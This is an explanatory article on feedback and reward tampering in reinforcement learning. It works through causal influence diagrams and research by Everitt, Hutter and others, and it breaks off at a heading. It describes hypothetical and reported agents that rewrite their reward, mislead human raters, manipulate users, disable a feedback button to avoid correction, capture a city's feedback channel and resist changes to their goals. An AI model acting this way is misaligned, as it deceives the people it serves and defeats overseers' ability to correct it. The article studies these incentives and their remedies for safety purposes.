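# Feedback tampering in reinforcement learning: what causal influence diagrams show about the incentive and its remedies

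## Reward, feedback and causal influence diagrams

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. A reward function computes that number. Writing a good reward function by hand is very hard for a task such as holding a useful conversation, so developers train one on feedback from people, in the form of ratings, comparisons between two outputs, demonstrations or corrections. The agent can then raise its reward by doing the task better, or by influencing the feedback, or the people who give it, so that the trained reward function becomes easier to satisfy. The second of these is a failure called feedback tampering.

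Feedback tampering is a type of reward tampering, which covers any change that an agent makes to the process that computes its reward. Researchers have divided reward tampering into types differently over time. An agent that exploits a flaw in its reward function without changing the function is instead engaged in reward gaming. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but finds that it gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. They ask when a learner has an incentive to tamper and which designs remove that incentive. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of what an agent can affect and what its objective depends on.

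### The decision process and its two reward functions

The underlying model is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts over time. At step t the world is in state S_t and the agent takes action A_t. The world then moves to state S_{t+1} with probability T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t), which depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). The function T is the same at every step. Each state brings a reward R_t. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode of fixed length.

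How much of the world the state must include depends on the agent. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough. For an agent that interacts with the wider world, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that the state may have to include the entire universe. The environment the agent acts on then includes the computer that calculates the reward and the person who rates the agent.

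Textbook treatments assume that the designer has picked the right reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop that assumption by writing the reward as R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t), where R is a fixed template and Θ_t is the set of its parameters at step t. In their running example, an agent in a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is one parameter times the number of diamonds in the area, plus a second parameter times the number of rocks. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward function, Θ*, has the values +1 and −1. The implemented reward function, Θ_t, is the pair of values the computer uses at step t. If both of those are +1, an agent that brings in three diamonds and three rocks observes a reward of 6, while the intended reward function would give 0.

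When the reward function comes from human feedback, a reward model learns Θ_t from the feedback data D_t. The user hopes that Θ_t will come to match Θ* as the data accumulate, but this depends on the agent not interfering with the data.

### Nodes, arrows and a three-step example

Influence diagrams date from Howard and Matheson's 1984 work on modelling decisions. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also represent causes, meaning that intervening on a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it. The arrows may not form a loop.

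A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for a choice by the agent. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent maximizes, and if there are several the agent maximizes their expected sum. Every other variable is a chance node, drawn as a circle. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable may causally influence the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it makes that choice. The policy can depend only on the variables linked in this way.

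In the causal influence diagram of a three-step Markov decision process, the states S_1, S_2 and S_3 stand in a row, with a solid arrow from each to the next. A solid arrow also runs from each state to its own reward, R_1, R_2 or R_3, and the rewards are the utility nodes. Solid arrows run from action A_1 to S_2 and from A_2 to S_3. There is no third action because the episode ends. Dotted arrows run from S_1 to A_1 and from S_2 to A_2.

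If the agent does not know its reward function, the modeller adds a chance node Θ with arrows to all three rewards and no information link to either action. A_2 also needs dotted arrows from the earlier state, action and rewards, because past rewards are evidence about Θ. If the reward function can change during the episode, Θ splits into Θ_1, Θ_2 and Θ_3, and the modeller has to decide whether to draw an arrow from A_1 to Θ_2, since arrows like this represent the possibility of tampering.

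### Two rules for reading a diagram

The first rule is that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from one of its decisions through X to a utility node. Along such a path, the decision can affect X, and the agent has a reason to change X because X can affect its utility.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results through attendance. But no path leads from the lecturer's decision to illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on illness, even if they would like students to be healthy.

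An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), did not require a path from the agent's decision to X. An agent had an incentive on X if it would gain from being given control of X. Carey and colleagues objected that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program cannot bring this about.

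The 2019 paper also introduced the second rule. If every directed path from X to a utility node passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing X only by making X more informative about something else.

In this example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to maximize a user's fitness. Physical activity affects fitness directly, but the system cannot observe it. It sees only a step count from a fitness tracker, which affects fitness only through the system's recommendation. Suppose the user is equally likely to be active or inactive, the tracker is right 7 times in 10, and the right recommendation is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Following the tracker then has an expected value of 0.7. New firmware that makes the tracker always right raises this to 1. A hack that makes the tracker always report an active user lowers it to 0.5, since the report now carries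 no information. The system therefore gains from making the step count more accurate, but not from inflating it.

If the designer had instead rewarded the system for each step counted, the diagram would have an arrow directly from step count to utility, and the hack would be the system's best option. The same contrast applies to human feedback. An agent that uses ratings only as evidence for its later choices benefits from accurate ratings, while an agent whose reward rises with the ratings benefits from high ones.

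(Strictly, the firmware in this example lies upstream of the system's only decision, so the question is what the system would gain if it could reach it. For an incentive in the narrower sense of Carey and colleagues, the system would need an earlier action that affects the firmware, such as permission to install updates.)

Before either kind of reading, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, delete the information links that cannot help an optimal decision. If the tracker also displays an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone, the estimate gives the system no new information. Without the link from the estimate to the decision, no path leads from the estimate to fitness, so there is no incentive to improve or distort it.

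Both rules are much better at ruling out incentives than at establishing them. An arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X, but Y may not actually depend on X at all. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use a diagram only to claim that an instrumental goal is absent, never that one is present. Such a claim is only as reliable as the diagram's missing arrows, each of which is an assumption about the world that needs justification.

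An incentive follows from the objective and the environment. An agent may be too weak to find it, or may act in line with it for some other reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable.

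### The content recommender

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the first rule to a system that picks posts for a social media user to maximize clicks. The example draws on a concern of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggested that such a system could learn to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

In the diagram, the choice of posts is the only decision, and clicks are the utility. The user's original opinions and the posts both affect the user's influenced opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. A directed path therefore runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to control what the user thinks.

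A hypothetical example shows how the path can matter. Suppose a user clicks on 40 percent of neutral posts, which leave the user's opinions unchanged. The user at first clicks on only 30 percent of inflammatory posts, but after seeing 20 of them is angry enough to click on 80 percent of the rest. Over 100 posts, neutral content gets 40 clicks. Inflammatory content gets 70, with 6 from the first 20 posts and 64 from the other 80, so a system that plans over all 100 posts picks the inflammatory ones.

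The designer can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, since reading posts changes what people think. But the arrow from influenced opinions to the objective is a design choice, and the proposed remedy removes it. The system's reward becomes the number of clicks that a model *predicts* from the user's original opinions. In the invented case, the model predicts 30 clicks for 100 inflammatory posts and 40 for neutral ones, so the system picks the neutral posts. Posts still influence opinions under this design, but that influence no longer affects the reward.

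This works only if the prediction excludes the effect of changed opinions. A model fitted to the logs of users who have already read 100 inflammatory posts would learn a click rate of 70 percent for such posts, and the system would go back to serving them even though the diagram, as drawn, contains no path through influenced opinions. Carey and colleagues, who had used the same example a year earlier, suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one that learns from users who each saw a single post. They also warn about proxies in general. If two variables move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other, so ruling out the second achieves little in practice.

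### What the 2021 criterion proves

The definition behind these examples compares the agent's utility U with U(X_d), the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under an alternative decision d while the agent's actual decision stayed in force everywhere else. Carey and colleagues say that there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation of positive probability and some d for which the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U. In the recommender case, the optimal choice is the inflammatory posts, which get 70 clicks. If the user saw those posts but held the opinions that neutral posts would have left, the clicks would fall to 30, so there is a control incentive on the user's opinions. Under the redesigned objective, swapping the opinions does not change the utility.

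The 2021 paper calls this an instrumental control incentive, and its graphical criterion is the first reading rule. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The paper proves that the criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that without such a path, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, then X_d equals X. If none runs from X to a utility node, replacing X's value does not change utility. Completeness means that with such a path, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive. The proof in the 2020 version builds one by letting every variable along the path copy the one before it, with values 0 and 1, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, and forcing X to the value it would have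 had under decision 0 lowers utility to 0.

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but even the three-step process above has two. The soundness half extends fairly easily to several decisions. If we fix the agent's policy for its later actions, those actions behave like chance nodes, so the one-decision argument applies to the remaining action.

The completeness half does not extend to diagrams with several decisions. In the diagram A_1 → X → A_2 → U, the path from A_1 to U passes through X, but A_2 can always be chosen optimally without observing X, so no model with this diagram gives an incentive on X. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) contains the first completeness result for several decisions, limited to diagrams whose decisions can be solved one after another. It concerns the value of observing a variable and leaves instrumental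 control incentives to future work.

Researchers still apply the criterion to sequences of actions. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) state that each action of an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onwards. Under the 2021 criterion, "can have" would be safer wording. Their alternative method optimizes each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The action still affects later states and rewards, but these no longer count towards its objective, so no directed path runs from the action through them to its utility. The claim that there is no control incentive on them relies on the sound half of the criterion, which rules out an incentive where there is no such path. A path to the overseer's approval remains, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge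 that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of that approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

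## 2007 to 2018: Early models of agents that alter their own reward

More than a decade before anyone applied influence diagrams to reward tampering, researchers were asking what an agent would do if it could rewrite the code that defines its goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), a technical report that later papers cite in its 2007 version, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. While the program acts in the world, a routine called the proof searcher looks for improvements to the program's code. It uses axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the initial code and a utility function u, which assigns a value to the program's expected future. The program adopts a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

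Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, which is part of its code, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Because a harmless-looking rewrite could open the way to a destructive one, the proof must count all the later rewrites that the first one leads to. The machine must check this before the rewrite, since a rewrite can delete the proof searcher itself. Replacing the utility function with one that always returns its maximum would fail this check, because the resulting program would no longer work towards the original goal.

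This rule protects the utility function but not the reward that goes into it. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the expected sum of reward inputs. He notes that in some environments the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and that the machine may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

In 2008 Omohundro made a more general but informal argument. A system that pursues a goal will expect to achieve more of it if its future self pursues the same goal, so almost any sufficiently intelligent system should resist changes to its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later worked out the conditions under which this argument holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

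### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an agent that changes its inputs and leaves its utility function alone. They modelled this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action in the environment with a small program that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

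A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program a box that alters its observations to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that such a box exists, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if we assume the maximum reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

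Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent whose goal depends only on its observations uses the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses it to make its inputs predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from data it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a special case where the only alternative to the original code is a program that always sets the reward to 0, an optimal reinforcement learner receives full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems, and the survival result relies on this special case. They also remark that a Gödel machine would use the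 box, since doing so requires no change to its utility function.

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward channel.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its raw inputs. If the agent cares about whether the floor is clean, and its model includes the delusion box, a false report of a clean floor brings no utility. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepted that this approach needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

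### Agents that learn what to value

All these agents start out with a fixed utility function. In 2011 Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating it on its history of actions and observations. To evaluate an action a, it considers every possible future history h and computes

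Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

The second factor, P(U | h), is the probability that the agent would assign to utility function U if history h occurred. The agent can therefore influence it by choosing which evidence it will see. Whether that is a problem depends on the updating rule.

In an invented example, a user wants either an easy task or a hard one, with equal probability. The agent always succeeds at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one half the time. Its utility is 1 if it completes the task the user wants and 0 otherwise. If the agent asks a neutral question and gets a truthful answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It could instead ask a leading question that makes every user choose the easy task. If the updating rule treats this answer as truthful, the agent becomes certain that the user wants the easy task and expects a utility of 1, so it prefers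 the leading question.

If the rule takes account of how the question was put, the answer to a leading question carries no information. The agent's odds stay at 50:50, so the best it can do is the easy task, with an expected value of 0.5, and asking the neutral question is better. Uncertainty about values therefore doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper with the evidence, because the designer also has to define correctly what counts as evidence.

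Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out conditions under which agents that learn their values have an incentive to manipulate the learning process, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In the 2016 model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, an action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the choice of the utility function u_{t+1} it will have at the next step. The agent can therefore change its utility function at every step without giving anything up. This exaggerates what any real agent can do, but a safety result that holds under this assumption should also hold for weaker agents. The utility function u_t corresponds to the implemented reward function Θ_t. The designer judges the agent by u_1, the function it started with.

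The three agents differ in how they evaluate a plan. For an action a_t after history h, the hedonistic agent computes

Q(h, a_t) = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV(h′)],

where h′ is the history after the action and its result, V is the value of what follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility. The other two agents use u_t in place of u_{t+1}, and keep using it for every future step. They differ only in who they expect to choose the later actions.

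| Agent | Utility function that scores a predicted future | Policy expected to choose later actions | Attitude to changing its utility function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one in force at that future time | Either (the result is the same) | Seeks changes that make utility easy to get |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

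Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program whose text interface has a bug. The program can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is worth 1, the program wins 80 percent of its games, and after the change it would play carelessly and win 5 percent. The hedonistic agent compares 1 with 0.8 and types the command. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so it compares 0.8 with 0.8 and has no preference. The realistic agent compares 0.05 with 0.8 and plays chess.

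The paper proves that always choosing the constant function is optimal for the hedonistic agent, because it achieves the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). It also proves that, for the ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in a self-modification have equal value, so an optimal agent may damage itself by accident.

The theorem for the realistic agent assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions of its environment depend directly on past modifications. Under this assumption, if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions according to u_1 in the events that actually occur.

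The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose that all actions up to step t are optimal, and that at step t the agent installs a new policy that would act worse, by u_1, after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some positive probability, installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and keeping the original policy. The choice at step t was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent never installs such a policy.

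Hibbard had already shown that an agent of this general kind would not modify itself, but he assumed that it changes itself only for a strict gain. His result therefore shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, yet it may still damage itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids such damage, however the agent breaks ties.

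The theorem does not rule out the delusion box. The paper notes that a realistic chess program might still hack the chessboard program so that it reports wins, because this changes the utility function's input and not the function itself. The paper also lists problems that arise when the agent succeeds in protecting its goal. If the designers specified u_1 incorrectly, the agent will resist correction. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. An agent trained on human feedback is supposed to have a changing reward function, so the remedy for self-modification can cause problems in the setting where feedback tampering occurs.

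### Decision processes with corrupt rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn if it cannot trust the rewards it sees, whatever the cause. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one element, a corruption function C, to the usual decision process. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), but the agent observes C_s(Ṙ(s)). The corruption could come from a software bug, a broken sensor, a hijacked reward channel or a supervisor whom the agent has deceived.

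They measure performance by regret, the amount of true reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world. The worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds that the agent considers possible. Their impossibility result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

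"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. In a simplified version, the robot chooses at each step between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. In one possible world, these observations are correct. In another, both are corrupt, and the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a fraction f of its T steps in the shower, its regret is (1 − f)T in the first world and fT in the second. Whatever the value of f, its regret is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, which is half the worst possible regret of T.

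The general proof pairs every world with its mirror image in the same way. The mirror world replaces each true reward Ṙ(s) with 1 − Ṙ(s) and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy therefore loses as much true reward in the mirror world as it gains in the original.

This result is weak in one respect, because it allows absurd kinds of corruption. If the robot knows that at most one of the two states is corrupt, it can rule out the mirror world. The true rewards in the shower and kitchen may still be (1, 0), (0, 0) or (1, 1), but the shower is at least as good as the kitchen in all three cases, so the robot loses no reward by choosing the shower.

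Corrupted reward can cause large losses when there are more states. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In the worst case, both lose an average of 1 − 1/n in true reward per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

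The result for the second agent is more surprising, since it does not try to maximise the reward it observes. Suppose it has explored every state and chosen the one it judges best. There is another world with identical observations in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in this world, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. Treating reward as evidence helps only if the agent can check that evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning it cannot, because it learns a state's reward only while in that state. The paper's main remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in another state.

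The model is limited for studying feedback tampering because its corruption function is fixed and depends only on the current state. To represent an agent that persuades a rater today and benefits from a changed reward function next week, the modeller must include the rater's opinions and the reward function in the state, which hides the steps by which those opinions change the reward function.

### Human comparisons during training

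In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which replaced the environment's reward signal with a person's judgements. The person compares short segments of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts.

The model assumes that the probability of preferring a segment grows exponentially with its total reward, as the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains. If the predicted rewards of two segments add up to x and y, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^x / (e^x + e^y), or about 73 percent for totals of 2 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the comparisons. To make each comparison informative, the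 system picks the segments on which several copies of the reward model disagree most.

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a database in which each entry holds two segments and a label. The label is 0, 0.5 or 1 in the fixed format, or any number between 0 and 1 in the paper's own variant. This database is the feedback data D_t.

The important change is that the comparisons continue while the agent learns. If a developer fits a reward function to a finished set of demonstrations, nothing the agent does afterwards can alter the data. Here the agent's actions produce the segments that the person judges, and those judgements change the implemented reward function, which then scores the agent's later actions.

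An agent that plans ahead gains from changing its reward model only if its objective includes rewards the model computes after the change. Training can favour misleading behaviour even without such planning. If segments of behaviour that only look successful win comparisons, the reward model will learn to give them high rewards, and the agent will produce more of them.

### The 2018 catalogue

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drew causal graphs for three settings: the reward function is fixed before the agent starts, a human supplies the reward directly, or the agent learns the reward function interactively. Feedback tampering belongs mainly to the third setting, for which they discuss data corruption and decoupled reward data separately.

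Everitt and Hutter go through the graph one node at a time. For a node that stands for a function, such as the reward function, they ask whether the designer could have specified it wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent's actions could change it. For a signal or a state, they ask whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could interfere with it. In the first setting, they identify several distinct failures. An automated system administrator finds the variable in memory that holds its reward and increases it. Another agent, which receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, writes its own update to the reward function. A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that most of the examples are hypothetical.

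One remedy is to evaluate simulated futures with the present reward function, an idea credited to Schmidhuber. An agent that foresees changes to itself will not necessarily protect its reward function. If its goal is to maximize the reward *signal*, it has no reason to preserve the function that produces that signal, and will let one that gives higher rewards replace it. An agent with foresight protects its reward function only if it also evaluates the future with its present one, as the realistic agent does.

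Their causal graphs contain the actions, states and rewards but do not mark which quantities the agent maximizes. An agent that pursues the reward signal therefore has the same graph as one that judges simulated futures, and only the accompanying formulas differ. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with the first version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which uses utility nodes to show the agent's objective in the diagram.

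## August 2019: Feedback tampering modelled as a separate problem

The August 2019 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* sorts reward tampering by the part of the reward process that the agent changes. An agent normally earns reward by changing the world to match its objective, for instance by reaching a goal state. In every case of tampering, Everitt and Hutter write, the agent instead changes its objective to match the world, for instance by making every state count as a goal state.

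A reward function can also change because a user corrects it or because a fault damages it. The new parameters could be identical in each case, so Everitt and Hutter distinguish the cases by cause and count only changes the agent brings about as tampering. This distinction matters most for agents trained through human feedback, because their reward functions have to change often.

### Three kinds of reward tampering

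In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the code or parameters that compute its reward, or the resulting number. For example, Everitt and Hutter put the two reward parameters of their rocks-and-diamonds grid on tiles that the agent can reach. Each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The parameters start at the values the user intends, but the agent gets the most reward by flipping the rock parameter to +1 and filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. The paper compares this to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. Such experiments gave rise to the word "wireheading", which many researchers use for reward tampering in general.

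In feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback data or the person who provides it, while the code that computes the reward still processes the feedback as its designers intended. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had called reward-function tampering the easy wireheading problem and feedback tampering the hard one. A designer can try to stop a finished reward function from changing, but one that learns from feedback has to change to match what the user wants.

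In RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), the agent falsifies the information the reward function receives about the world. In the paper's example, the agent and the reward function both see only the nine tiles around the agent. The agent can collect fake diamonds, which cover part of this view and move with it, like pictures taped in front of a camera. If it then walks to the goal area, the reward function registers diamonds there. The tampering path is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, where O_2 is the observation at step 2 and Θ^O_2 determines how the state produces it. The remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the state instead of on the observation. The agent's observations then affect its reward only through its own later actions, so it has a reason to keep them informative and no reason to fake them. The agent must also judge a plan by its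 present beliefs about future states, since otherwise it could gain by corrupting its later beliefs. In practice, it is hard for the designer to find the part of a learned representation that stands for real diamonds and not for pictures of them.

One defence against tampering is to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and Hutter do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers, so they look for objectives under which the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Isolation also cannot stop the agent from misleading the person who gives the feedback, since even a perfectly secure channel would transmit that person's ratings.

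### Online reward modelling

The learner in the paper's section on feedback tampering uses online reward modelling. "Online" means that the reward function is still being learned while the agent acts, as in the 2017 method based on human comparisons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modelling as a research direction for tasks whose objective the user understands only implicitly and so cannot write down.

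At each step t, the user supplies feedback data D_t, which may be empty. The reward model RM then computes the implemented reward function from all the data so far:

Θ_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t).

The agent receives the reward R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t) and chooses its next action. It therefore starts optimizing for its first guess at the intended reward function Θ* immediately, and the guess changes as more data arrive. The data can be comparisons, demonstrations, advice about the value of an action, or verbal instructions. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such data may be more reliable and efficient than having a human supply a number at every step. The data can also be about states the agent is not currently in, which helps against some kinds of corruption.

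The usual reward model is naive. It takes all the data at face value, regardless of whether the person understood what they were judging or gave the answer freely.

Developers train the reward function online to catch reward gaming. If the agent finds a behaviour that gets too much reward, the user can give feedback against it, and training then lowers the reward for that behaviour. An agent that plans ahead can defeat this safeguard by obtaining favourable feedback or preventing unfavourable feedback.

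An invented example shows how an agent can get more reward by preventing the user from correcting its reward function. Suppose a flaw in the function gives 1 point per step for a useless behaviour, while the intended task earns 0.4. If the agent exploits the flaw, the user corrects it after one step, and the agent earns 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 points over ten steps. If the agent instead spends the first step disabling the feedback button, it earns nothing for that step but can exploit the flaw for the other nine, for a total of 9 points.

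The paper's algorithm for a standard agent shows where this preference comes from. For every possible policy, the agent uses its model of the environment to simulate the remaining states, feedback and rewards of the episode. It then acts on the policy with the highest total reward. The simulated reward at a future step k comes from Θ_k, so the agent gives a policy credit for any lenient reward function that the policy brings about, as the hedonistic agent of 2016 does.

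This assumes that the agent can predict how its actions affect the feedback. Everitt and Hutter mostly use one diagram for both the real environment and the agent's beliefs about it. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn the general structure of its environment, whether or not its designers want it to.

### The wanted and unwanted paths

The causal influence diagram of online reward modelling adds the intended reward function Θ* and the feedback data D_1, D_2 and D_3 to the three-step decision process described earlier. Each D_t has arrows from Θ* and the state S_t, because people's feedback depends on both what they want and the situation they are in. In the main version of the diagram, arrows run directly from the feedback data to the rewards. An appendix adds the implemented reward functions Θ_1, Θ_2 and Θ_3 as nodes between them, which makes the paths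 easier to trace.

The path that the designer wants the agent to use is

A_1 → S_2 → R_2.

The agent moves a diamond into the goal area, and the reward rises because the state is better. The unwanted path has the same beginning and end:

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2.

Here the action changes the state, the state changes the feedback, the feedback changes the reward function, and the new reward function gives a higher reward. The effect lasts because Θ_3 depends on D_2 as well as D_3, so feedback that the agent influences at step 2 can still raise its reward at step 3, even if the user gives no further feedback.

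A third path, A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, passes through the agent's second action. If this were the only path through D_2, the agent would gain only from more informative feedback, as the calorie recommender does with its step count. The unwanted path reaches the reward without passing through any later action, so the agent may also gain from changing the *content* of the feedback. Everitt and Hutter reserve the term "tampering incentive" for cases like this, where the agent can influence a variable and would gain from changing its value for reasons other than better information.

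The diagram has no path from the agent's actions to D_1, which comes before the first action. No arrow runs from Θ* to the rewards, so the user's real wishes affect the agent's reward only through the feedback. No arrow runs into Θ* either, so nothing the agent does changes the user's real wishes as the analysis defines them. If the agent talks the user into a new opinion, the diagram represents this as a change in the state, which includes the user, and then in the feedback. The intended reward function stays the same, an assumption that later work questions.

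The arrows alone do not show whether a path represents good or bad behaviour. An agent that asks a well-informed user for honest advice changes the state, and through it the feedback and the reward function, just as an agent that seeks only approval does. The two cases differ in the probabilities attached to the arrow from S_2 to D_2, which determine how well the feedback reflects Θ* in each state.

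### Examples of feedback tampering

The paper gives several informal examples, each labelled real, possibly real or hypothetical. In one hypothetical case, a city puts an AI system in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents tell the system their preferences through a website. While experimenting with improvements to the site, the system learns that it can submit any number of preferences itself. It soon approves all its own actions, including the action of approving its own actions, and the residents' views count for less and less. The agent has taken over the channel that carries the residents' feedback without changing any resident's mind.

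In another hypothetical case, a robot influences its user's answer without altering the feedback channel. Rocks are easier for it to collect than diamonds, so it tells the user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then asks which they would like. The user answers "rocks", and the naive reward model, which receives only the answer, treats it as a sincere request.

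In the third case, which Everitt and Hutter label "possibly real", a social network optimizes its users' reactions, such as likes. It does this by gradually wearing down a user's intellectual integrity until they like the posts it already shows them, rather than by finding posts that suit them. The content recommender described earlier behaves similarly.

None of the paper's examples of feedback tampering is labelled "real". The closest documented case appears among its examples of RF-input tampering. An agent being trained to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it looked, to a non-expert observer, as if it was holding the object. The case also fits the definition of feedback tampering, because the observer was supplying the feedback and the misleading view produced approval that then trained the reward function. Whether it counts as RF-input tampering or feedback tampering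 depends on whether the modeller treats the person as part of the reward function or as a source of data for it.

### The expert and the fool

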